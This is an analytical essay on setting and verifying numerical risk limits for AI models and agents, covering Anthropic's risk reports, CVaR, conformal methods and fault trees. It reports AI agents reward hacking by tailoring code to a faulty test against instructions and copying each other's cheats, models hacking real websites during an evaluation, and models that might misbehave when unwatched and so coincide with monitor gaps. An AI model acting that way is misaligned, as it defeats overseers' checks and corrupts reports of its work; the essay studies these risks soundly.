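The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter in one respect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised, regardless of what its competitors did, to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

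A model's absolute risk is the total probability that it causes harm, and its marginal risk is how much it adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose five equally large developers together create a 2% chance of catastrophe a year. If one withdrew, most of its users would move to the other four, and the total would fall only to 1.9%, so each developer's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. If each developer accepts a marginal risk of up to 0.2 points, all five pass, even though the total risk is still 2% a year.

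Anthropic says it made the change because a careful developer that stops alone gives up its safety research and influence, while the least careful developers set the pace. In the example, one developer's withdrawal would lower the total only slightly, and could raise it if that developer's safety research had been helping the others. But all five developers can make this argument, and if all five stopped, they would remove the whole 2%. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

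In its risk reports, Anthropic has to analyze the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if the marginal risk is small. If the absolute risk from the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it has to describe how its competitors compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. Where the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These conditions are useful, but they govern how Anthropic makes the decision and don't cap the risk.

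OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The cloud agent can fail an absolute limit and still pass a marginal one. In the earlier example, human administrators irreversibly lost the data of one customer a year. An agent that replaced them and failed on one task in 100 million would cause 0.1 losses a year. That is ten times the company's absolute limit of 0.01, but 0.9 fewer losses than before. A marginal limit seems more sensible here, because the humans' losses would disappear. A marginal limit is much less convincing when the agent is compared with another company's equally dangerous agent.

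The baseline also needs a fixed date. If each new model is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the risk from existing models, ten releases can add a full point even though each one passed. The increase should be measured in absolute terms, because doubling a risk of one in a million adds only one in a million, while raising a risk of one in a thousand by 5% adds fifty times as much.

### "Very low but not negligible"

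Anthropic publishes more about its risk estimates than its policy requires. It announced in February that its new risk reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it gives its overall ratings for misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers would reject) in words rather than numbers.

| Date | Rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
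| February 2026 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "low" |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the October rating, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave the February one. In April Anthropic judged that the risk had risen, but the label was too coarse to reflect the increase. In June the summary of a document on two newer models called their alignment risk "low". Anthropic later corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. Neither term has a number attached, so an outsider can't tell how large the error was.

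Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's argument implies a very low risk from the pathways it studied, and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The new rating could therefore mean that the risk had grown or that Anthropic trusted its estimate less.

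Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does have a formula behind the words. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* fills in the terms from the report. For severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment, the probability is "very low", the share left unprevented is "somewhat low", and the harm has no rating. One reader might take these words to mean 1% and 30%, which leaves 0.3% of the harm. Another might take them to mean 0.01% and 10%, which leaves 0.001%. Both readings are consistent with the report, although their results differ by a factor of 300.

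The step from evidence to "very low" is also hard to check. Anthropic supports that conclusion with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and direct tests. It rates severe, widespread misalignment as "unlikely" on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. If someone starts from even odds and each argument divides the odds of misalignment by four, the final probability is about 0.4%. If there is also a 5% chance that the models can hide their misbehavior, which would make all four arguments worthless, the probability rises to about 2.9%.

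Anthropic acknowledges this dependence. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and thezvi notes that, according to the report, many of the other claims fail if this one is false. He also doubts that the company would notice misbehavior as reliably as it assumes. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after incidents at OpenAI.

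Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in the same August report. Any risk estimate that assumed the filters were working for those conversations would have been too low, even if it used a careful measurement of their accuracy.

Outside reviews help, but they haven't replaced verbal risk ratings with numerical probabilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for risks from automated R&D, but it does not conclude that those risks were high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report.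 Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

A range such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 a year" would express the same doubt as a verbal rating and let readers check later whether it had been reasonable. Verbal ratings are still defensible, because nobody has the data for a precise probability and readers might assume a precise number had been measured. Anthropic also moved its own rating in an unfavorable direction, so the ratings aren't merely advertising.

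### Proposals for explicit numbers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo et al., 2025) proposes common tiers for advanced AI that combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity, as other safety-critical industries do. For the cloud company, such tiers might allow losing one customer's data once in 100 years, but losing 200 customers' data in one night only once in 100,000 years. Common tiers would also make two developers' claims comparable, which is impossible while each company chooses its own words.

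In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) separate setting an acceptable failure probability from verifying that a system meets it. A public authority first sets the probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. Engineers then test the system and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if this bound is below the authority's number. Levy and Perl want the authority's decision to affect civil liability, so that a developer couldn't redefine acceptable risk after an accident.

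The division of labor is attractive because statisticians have no special authority to decide how many accidents people should accept. The method proposed for the second stage is less convincing for language models because it was built for classifiers, such as a network that decides whether an image shows a pedestrian. It makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates the probability that confidence in a wrong answer would cross a chosen level. A second procedure averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

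On small networks of about 300 neurons, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates were within 1% of the true values. This is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for fairly common failures. But a failure rate of 10^-9 lies six standard deviations out on a normal curve, and if the true spread is 10% wider than the fitted one, the real rate is about 25 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution, and give language models with random typing errors as an example. They also exclude deliberate attacks.

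The margin for sampling error creates another problem. For n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) on a one-sided bound with 95% confidence. A margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 samples. A margin of 10^-9 requires 1.5 × 10^18, and the cloud agent would need 150 billion years to perform that many tasks. Bounds designed for rare events require far fewer tests, but still billions. The cloud agent also has no short list of wrong answers with a confidence for each, because it can destroy a database through countless sequences of commands.

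A public number could be combined with better statistics, so these difficulties aren't reasons to reject one. The objections to the number itself are about who chooses it, how precise it appears and what companies do once they have to meet it.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the acceptable probability, since developers profit from the risk that others bear. But a national regulator's decision would also affect people in other countries, who can be harmed by the same model and have no vote there. Copying an existing standard doesn't settle which limit to use either, because the limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000 among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite. Still, without a public decision, each developer sets its own limit and its customers never learn what it is.

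False precision is a stronger objection to an estimate than to a limit. The cloud company can choose to tolerate exactly one loss in 100 years, just as a city can set a speed limit without knowing how fast anyone drives. But it would be wrong to report the agent's rate as 0.8 × 10^-9 when the evidence is consistent with any rate from 10^-10 to 10^-6. With a range that wide, nobody knows whether the agent meets the limit.

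The incentive to estimate low is probably the hardest problem to remove. If a company asks five independent teams for an estimate, each as likely to be too low as too high, and reports the lowest, that estimate will be below the true rate 97% of the time, even if every team is honest. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about each step of a scenario, so that nobody controls the final figure. Capability limits are also subject to this pressure. In 2026 Anthropic revised its definitions for both automated research and new biological weapons, and thezvi expects any leading developer to change a limit that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. Having a regulator make its own estimates would help more than changing the unit.

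### A limit on how well models predict text

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

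Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word, or piece of a word, that actually came next, then over N of them

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum, and developers would need further safeguards to go below it. Perplexity, unlike the risk of catastrophe, can be calculated on an ordinary computer by anyone with access to the model's probabilities, provided everyone uses the same text and corrects for the different ways models divide it.

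Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and its developer rewards success. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

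Kaplan's objection seems right for a limit that relies on perplexity alone. A developer might still use perplexity as an early signal that a model needs closer study, much as regulators use training computation. But it would not help in choosing a limit for the cloud agent, because the agent's perplexity stays the same when the company gives it permission to delete backups.

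## Limiting the probability of a loss or its average size

An agent with permission to delete backups can also do more damage at once, but the cloud company's limit counts events regardless of their size. To limit the size of losses as well as their frequency, a company can cap the expected loss or the average loss in the worst cases. Both caps have weaknesses that a limit on probability doesn't, and the second is especially hard to check.

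### Definitions

Let L be the loss from one task, in dollars. For nearly every task it is zero. A cap on expected loss requires

E[L] ≤ m,

where E[L] is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If every failure counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is simply the probability of failure. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that it then equals the probability of failure on demand, which IEC 61508 limits for rarely used safety devices. On a dollar scale, larger failures count for more.

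A chance constraint requires

P(L > ℓ) ≤ ε,

so losses above a line ℓ may occur on at most a fraction ε of tasks. The cloud company's limit is a chance constraint with ε = 10^-9, and a limit line for a frequency-fatality curve amounts to a series of them, one for each number of deaths. Financial analysts usually express the same rule through value at risk, VaR_ε, the smallest amount that losses exceed with a probability of at most ε. The constraint holds exactly when VaR_ε ≤ ℓ.

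Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases:

CVaR_ε = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε VaR_u du.

A cap requires CVaR_ε ≤ c. In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that makes CVaR much easier to work with:

CVaR_ε = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / ε }.

Here t is a guess at where the worst cases begin. The formula adds to t the average amount by which the worst cases exceed it. The result is lowest at t = VaR_ε, where it equals the tail average, so a company that finds any t for which the result is below c knows that it meets the cap.

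Keeping CVaR_ε at or below ℓ also satisfies the chance constraint at ℓ. CVaR_ε is the average of the worst ε fraction of losses and VaR_ε is the smallest of them, so VaR_ε is also at most ℓ, and the probability of a loss above ℓ is at most ε. Satisfying the chance constraint doesn't guarantee that CVaR_ε is at most ℓ, because the average of the worst losses can be far above the smallest.

### Two agents that fail equally often

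Suppose agent A loses $1 million with probability 10^-4 per task. Agent B loses $1 million with probability 9 × 10^-5 and $1 billion with probability 10^-5.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing $1 million or more | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| Expected loss per task | $100 | $10,090 |
| Average loss in the worst 10^-4 of tasks | $1 million | $100.9 million |

The last figure for B is 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $1 billion. Both agents satisfy a chance constraint that allows losses above $500,000 on one task in 10,000, and B would still satisfy it if its $1 billion loss were $1 trillion. Only A satisfies a CVaR cap of $2 million.

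A cap on expected loss would also rule out B. CVaR adds no information here because every loss falls within the worst 10^-4 of tasks, so CVaR is the expected loss multiplied by 10,000. CVaR becomes useful when there are also routine losses. An agent that wastes $100 of server time on every task has the same expected loss as A, but its worst tasks also cost only $100. A small customer could budget for that waste, but a single $1 million loss might bankrupt it.

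What counts as one loss also matters. Two versions of the cloud agent could both destroy a customer's data once in a billion tasks, at $20 million each time. The first fails independently on each task. The second works perfectly except that once in 20,000 years a faulty update makes it destroy 200 customers' data in one night, one customer per task. The loss per task has the same distribution for both, so any rule about single tasks must accept both or reject both.

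If L is instead the total loss in a year, both versions still have an expected loss of $200,000 and an average loss of $20 million over the worst 1% of years. They differ only further into the tail, where the worst 0.005% of years cost about $40 million under the first version and $4 billion under the second. A company that adopts CVaR therefore has to choose the period and the tail fraction to suit the disaster it fears.

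### Enormous losses and missing scales

A tiny probability of an enormous loss can dominate an expected loss. If the cloud agent causes ordinary disasters at its limit of 10^-9 per task, the expected loss is 10^-9 × $20 million, or two cents per task. Suppose an engineer adds a 10^-13 chance per task that the agent sets off a failure across the whole economy, costing $10 trillion. That adds a dollar per task, fifty times as much as everything else, for an event that would happen once in a million years. A guess of 10^-15 would add only one cent, and no test the company could run would show which guess is better.

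CVaR has the same problem. The average over the worst 10^-9 of tasks is about $1 billion with the first guess and $30 million with the second. Neither guess changes the probability of a disaster much, so the chance constraint is almost unaffected. If the economy-wide failure is possible, leaving it out would be a bad choice. It seems better to give such an event its own limit, with its own argument, than to have a guess about it determine how carefully the agent should handle databases.

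Expected loss and CVaR also require a number for every loss. Dollars work for a shop's order history, but if the agent deletes a hospital's records, somebody has to put deaths and money on one scale. The scales used for language models are even less meaningful. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 might be very toxic at work but acceptable in a historical study. A score of 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as 0.4, but an average treats it that way. A chance constraint only requires people to agree on which losses exceed the threshold.

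### Heavy tails

Even with a good scale, a sample can give a misleading tail average. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks lose more than $1 million, and that above this amount

P(L > x) = 0.01 × ($1 million / x)^1.1.

A loss ten times as large is then only about 13 times as rare. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The true average over the worst 1% of tasks is 1.1 / 0.1 = 11 times the starting point, or $11 million.

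The company runs tests until it has seen 100 losses above $1 million, and averages them. More than half of the true average of $11 million comes from losses above $534 million, but only one in 1,000 losses above $1 million is that large. About nine times in ten, a sample of 100 contains no loss that large, and the estimate then averages $5.1 million. In the remaining samples it averages $67 million. So the company will most likely be reassured by an estimate that is far too low, and otherwise it will probably get one that is far too high. From the same data, the company could estimate how often losses exceed $1 million to within about 10%.

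If the exponent were 1 or less instead of 1.1, the true tail average would be infinite, although the average computed from any sample would still be finite. A company can avoid an infinite average by setting a maximum loss, but the tail average then depends on the maximum. In the example above, counting every loss over $1 billion as $1 billion gives a tail average of $6.0 million, and a maximum of $1 trillion gives $8.5 million.

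For the cloud company, a few chance constraints at different loss sizes look more practical than a CVaR cap. It could allow the loss of one or more customers' data once in 100 years, ten or more customers' data once in 2,000 years, and 100 or more customers' data once in 40,000 years. Checking these limits requires only counting events, not estimating an average that one unseen disaster could change. But losing nine customers' data would still count the same as losing one customer's, and the company would have no data for checking the strictest limit.

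Companies that test agents before release are starting to consider such rules. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Scale AI test for finding the cheapest amount of human review at which an agent is reliable enough. Users can add a chance constraint or a CVaR cap. The paper's case study, in which agents audited patient records, used neither and required only that 76% of the final results be correct. The final check had 375 cases, so the worst 5% would have been about 19 cases and the worst 1% fewer than four.

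### Choosing prompts and filtering answers

Most applications to language models have used toxicity scores, which other models can assign easily and which can't exceed 1. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used value at risk to choose a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. They tried 20 prompts on 3,500 queries with Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model.

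On new queries, the prompt with the most helpful answers broke the limit, while the most helpful prompt among those that had passed stayed within it. The rule improves on choosing by average quality, but it does not restrict the other 7.5% of answers, about 260 in a test of that size.

The 95% confidence also depends on the test queries resembling real ones. If the company knows how real queries differ, it can partly correct for this by keeping mainly the test queries that resemble them. Zollo and colleagues tried this when moving from ordinary queries to deliberately harmful ones. They bounded the median toxicity, where data is most plentiful. Their uncorrected upper bound was 0.00078, slightly below the 0.00083 they observed, so it failed. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held but was about 19 times the observed value.

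The framework of Zollo and colleagues can also limit CVaR. In 2025 Chen and colleagues derived a tighter bound on CVaR and used it to filter answers. In their method, a model keeps writing answers to a prompt until one gets a machine toxicity score below a cutoff. They use prompts whose answers people have rated to choose a cutoff that keeps an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the human ratings below a target. The method is conformal, meaning it calibrates a system on past cases without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

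They tested it with the model Llama 2 7B on 10,000 prompts, using 6,000 to set the cutoff and the other 4,000 to check it. The tails were the worst 50%, 25% and 10%, and the targets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. Toxicity on the 4,000 prompts stayed within the targets. The "human" ratings came from a standard toxicity model and the machine ratings from a deliberately biased version of it, so the experiment is better evidence for the statistics than for agreement with people. The guarantee also becomes exact only as the number of rated prompts grows without limit.

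Conformal risk control gives a guarantee for any number of cases, and its formula shows what a stricter tail costs. Suppose the cloud agent has a setting λ for how dangerous a command must look before it asks a person. The company works out the loss L_i(λ) that each of N past tasks would have caused at each setting, and picks the highest setting for which

(B + Σ L_i(λ)) / (N + 1) ≤ m.

B, the largest possible loss, stands in for the unknown loss on the next task. If the next task comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, its expected loss is at most m. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extended this bound to CVaR by replacing each loss L, including B, with t + max(L − t, 0)/ε, the expression from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. The paper applied the method to tumor images and battery storage.

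Suppose the tests show no losses at all. The best choice of t is then zero, and the condition becomes

N + 1 ≥ B / (εc).

If the cloud agent could at worst destroy the data of all 1,000 customers, B is $20 billion. With a cap of $20 million on the average loss over the worst fraction ε of tasks, the company needs 1,000/ε tasks without a loss. If ε is 10%, that is 10,000 tasks, or less than a day of normal use. If ε is one in a million, it is a billion tasks, or 100 years of normal use, and if ε is one in a billion, it is 100,000 years.

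Real tasks also change over time, and an attacker may change them on purpose. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that tasks stay similar. Their method adjusts a setting after every task, making it stricter when losses are above the target. It guarantees that the average of the worst losses so far exceeds the target by no more than a margin that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. They tested it on investment portfolios and toxic language-model output.

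This guarantee is very general, but it is very weak when the tail is small. After T tasks, with losses scaled from 0 to 1, the main part of the margin is about 1/(4ε²√T) for small ε. A margin above 1 is useless because no loss can exceed 1. The main part falls below 1 after about 900 tasks for the worst 10% of tasks, but only after about 6 × 10^22 tasks for the worst one in a million. The method may work much better in practice than in the worst case, but a company that counted on this would be relying on experience rather than on the guarantee.

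### Training on the worst answers

Developers can also change the model itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to produce answers with a high average score from a reward model, which predicts what people prefer. Risk-Averse RLHF, a method from 2024, instead raises the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction of answers to each prompt.

A developer who uses it has to fix that fraction before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets the user choose the fraction afterward (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*). They trained it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it on fractions in between. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, and they repeated some of them with models of up to 8 billion.

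In a test that asked models to continue toxic and harmless text, the worst 20% of the untrained model's answers had an average toxicity of 0.46. Training with the older method on the worst 90% of answers, which is close to training on the average, reduced this to 0.29. Training on the worst 10% reduced it to about 0.11, and the adjustable model did equally well. So concentrating on the tail helps, at least for tails this wide. The same kind of automatic rater supplied both the reward and the test scores, but a separate language model used as a judge gave a broadly similar ranking.

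The same training would be very wasteful for a rare failure. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a simple version discards every answer outside the chosen tail. If the tail is the worst 10%, the developer uses one answer in ten, but if it is the worst one in a million, the developer would have to generate a million answers to use one.

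A less obvious problem is that this training takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, which gives little weight to failures on rare prompts. In the earlier example, one task in a million involves two similarly named databases, and the agent deletes the live one once in a thousand tries at that task. The deletion makes up 1% of the worst 10% of responses to the task, so its weight after averaging over all tasks is 10^-6 × 0.01, or 10^-8. Even if the developer generated enough responses to see the deletion, the loss would have to be enormous to affect the training.

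Tail rules for agents have similar limitations so far. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that blocks an agent's next step if the estimated risk in the worst 5% of 200 sampled outcomes exceeds a threshold. Each estimate therefore rests on about ten outcomes. With this method, malicious instructions in the user's prompt still succeeded 45% of the time on average across four models, down from 77%.

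### From the worst 10% to one in a million

A cap on the average loss in a wide tail only weakly limits how often rarer, more severe events occur. The strictest target that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 was an average toxicity of 0.15 in the worst 10% of answers. A model could meet that target with the highest possible toxicity in 15% of those answers and none in the others, which would be 1.5% of all answers, or 15,000 in a million.

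A stricter target would in principle solve this. If the average over the worst 10% is at most 10^-5, then answers with the highest score have a probability of at most one in a million. But checking this would require measuring the average that precisely. Suppose two models behave identically except that one gives a maximally toxic answer once in a million times. Their averages over the worst 10% differ by about 10^-5, and a test with 6,000 answers has a 0.6% chance of including even one such answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of direct testing in general, including the work of Zollo and of Chen, and instead estimates the probability of reaching a given severity.

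A method that improves the worst 10% plausibly also improves the worst millionth if the rarest failures are more extreme versions of common ones, as a vicious insult may be of a rude remark. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, relies on a similar kind of regularity. This improvement is less likely for the cloud agent. Its worst 10% is a million tasks a year, and most of those probably involve nothing worse than an oversized server or a slow job. At the company's limit, only one of them destroys a customer's data every 100 years on average, so training the agent on those million tasks would mainly teach it to waste less server time.

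## Dividing the limit between the agent and its safeguards

The agent and its safeguards can meet the limit of 10^-9 together. A deletion command destroys a customer's data only if nothing outside the model blocks or undoes it, so an agent with good safeguards can make more mistakes without exceeding the limit. How many more depends on how good the safeguards are and whether they tend to fail at the same time as the agent.

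### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backward from a disaster. Engineers put the disaster at the top, write the failures that could produce it underneath, and then add the causes of each failure. They join causes with AND if all of them must occur together, and with OR if any one is enough.

For the cloud company, the top of the tree is the irreversible loss of a customer's production data. This requires the agent to issue a destructive command AND a permission check to let it through AND the backup to fail. The agent might issue the command because it confused two names OR followed an instruction planted by an attacker OR misread the request.

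Small probabilities joined by OR can be added. Suppose the three causes lead to a destructive command in 6 × 10^-8, 3 × 10^-8 and 10^-8 of tasks, for a total of 10^-7. Probabilities joined by AND can be multiplied, but only if the failures are independent. If the check misses one destructive command in ten and the backup fails one time in ten, the result exactly equals the limit: 10^-7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-9.

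An event tree starts with one event and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. At 10 million tasks a year, a rate of 10^-7 per task means one destructive command a year on average.

| Permission check | Backup | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the command | Not needed | No harm | 0.9 |
| Misses it | Restores the data | Temporary outage | 0.09 |
| Misses it | Fails | Data lost for good | 0.01 |

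The middle row gives an early warning. If these rates were right, the company would have only about a 0.4% chance of having to restore two or more databases in the same year. If it has to do so in the first year, it has good reason to doubt the rates before any customer has lost data.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

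### The agent's target

Let m be the share of catastrophic actions that the safeguards miss. The agent's target is then

target = limit / m = 10^-9 / 0.01 = 10^-7 per task.

The limit allows the agent one catastrophic action a year instead of one a century, which makes the rate much easier to measure.

The calculation is correct only if m is the miss rate for the catastrophic actions the agent actually takes. Engineers might measure a miss rate of 1% on destructive commands they invented, but the agent's real mistakes could be harder to catch. Suppose somebody labels a live database as a test copy. The agent deletes it because it looks disposable, the permission check allows the deletion because test data needs no approval, and no backup exists because the backup system skips test data. The wrong label caused all three failures, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

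If 5% of the agent's catastrophic actions have a cause that also defeats the safeguards, and the safeguards miss 1% of the rest, then

m = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%,

and the target falls to 10^-9 / 0.0595, or about 1.7 × 10^-8. A company that overlooked the common cause and kept its agent at 10^-7 would lose a customer's data about once in 17 years instead of once in 100.

Better safeguards of the same kind would hardly help. If they missed only 0.1% of the other actions instead of 1%, the target would rise from 1.7 × 10^-8 to 2.0 × 10^-8. Cutting the common-cause share from 5% to 1% instead would raise the target to 5.0 × 10^-8. The company would do better to look for mislabeled databases than to buy a second backup system that skips the same data.

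Two safeguards can also fail from the same cause. The 1% miss rate came from multiplying two failure rates of 10%, which assumes the failures are independent. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables both, such as an expired password, they fail together about 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 1.8% of the time. Engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor.

### What the agent and its safeguards share

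Some companies will be tempted to use a language model as the permission check. If it is the same model as the agent, a request that misleads the agent may well mislead the check too. A model from another developer is probably better, but it was trained on much of the same text and may make the same wrong assumptions. A model that misbehaves only when it predicts that nobody will notice would be worse still, because its failures would coincide with gaps in the safeguards.

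One person's mistake can also cause both the agent and its safeguards to fail. The same administrator may set the agent's permissions and schedule the backups, so one misunderstanding about which customers are active would affect both. In the simplest case, an administrator gives the agent an account that can delete both the database and its backups.

The company can't expect to learn the common-cause share from experience. If there is one catastrophic action a year and 5% of such actions have a shared cause, it would see one such case every 20 years on average. It can look for shared passwords, accounts and labels, and test the safeguards with deliberate deletions on copies of real systems, but those tests include only the causes somebody thought of.

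### Failures that spread between agents

A company that handles 10 million tasks a year will run many copies of its agent at once. The copies share the model's flaws, and they can influence one another if they read each other's notes, code or logs.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

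Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round and another 64 to submit honest code. Nothing carried an "accepted" label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

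The 44% and 2% don't measure influence alone, because Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbors at random. A problem that leads more agents to cheat on their own will also give more agents cheating neighbors. The evidence that agents copy each other comes mainly from the experiments in which Vaid changed only the contents of the shared record.

These results count against formulas that assume independent failures. Each network had 191 agents that weren't planted. If each had cheated independently with a probability of 7%, about 13 would have cheated, and the chance of 57 or more (30%) cheating would have been practically zero. Testing agents one at a time would have badly underestimated both the average rate and the worst case.

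A simple correction shows how much spreading could matter. If each catastrophic action leads on average to R more, and R is below 1, then one spontaneous action grows into

1 + R + R² + ... = 1 / (1 − R)

actions in total. With R = 0.9 the total is ten, so to keep all catastrophic actions at 10^-7 per task, the company would have to keep the spontaneous ones at 10^-8. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no upper limit until something outside the agents stops the spread. Tests on single agents can't reveal R at all.

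Spreading also changes what a safeguard achieves. In one experiment, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which suggests that a shared model doesn't always mean shared failures. But 172 workers then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", and 59 of them cheated anyway. In the event tree above, a branch ends when a command is blocked, but it may need to continue if other agents can read about the blocked command.

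There are good reasons not to apply Vaid's percentages to the cloud agent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Agents also had a reason to copy the cheat, because it passed the test, but they have no reason to copy the mistaken deletion of a database. A risky shortcut, such as skipping a slow backup check before each deletion, could plausibly spread among cloud agents. R may therefore be close to zero for confusions and much higher for shortcuts.

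### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In engineering, probabilistic risk assessment means mapping the ways a system could fail and assigning a probability to each. Several groups have tried to adapt it to AI, usually for harms much larger than a lost database.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that a neural network, unlike a power grid, can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. The paper provides a workbook in which assessors trace possible harms forward from an AI system's abilities and backward from the damage, then place likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of exact values. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate.

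Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they may be too coarse for dividing a limit. The common cause made the cloud agent's target six times stricter, and a band that spans a factor of ten could hide that difference. Choosing high estimates is a sensible precaution for a single number, but the errors multiply when estimates are chained together. If the estimates for five steps are each three times too high, the result is 243 times too high.

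*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against particular unacceptable events. The paper recommends the same for AI. It notes that such guarantees are hard to give for models whose workings nobody fully understands, and calls for research into AI systems with provable safety properties.

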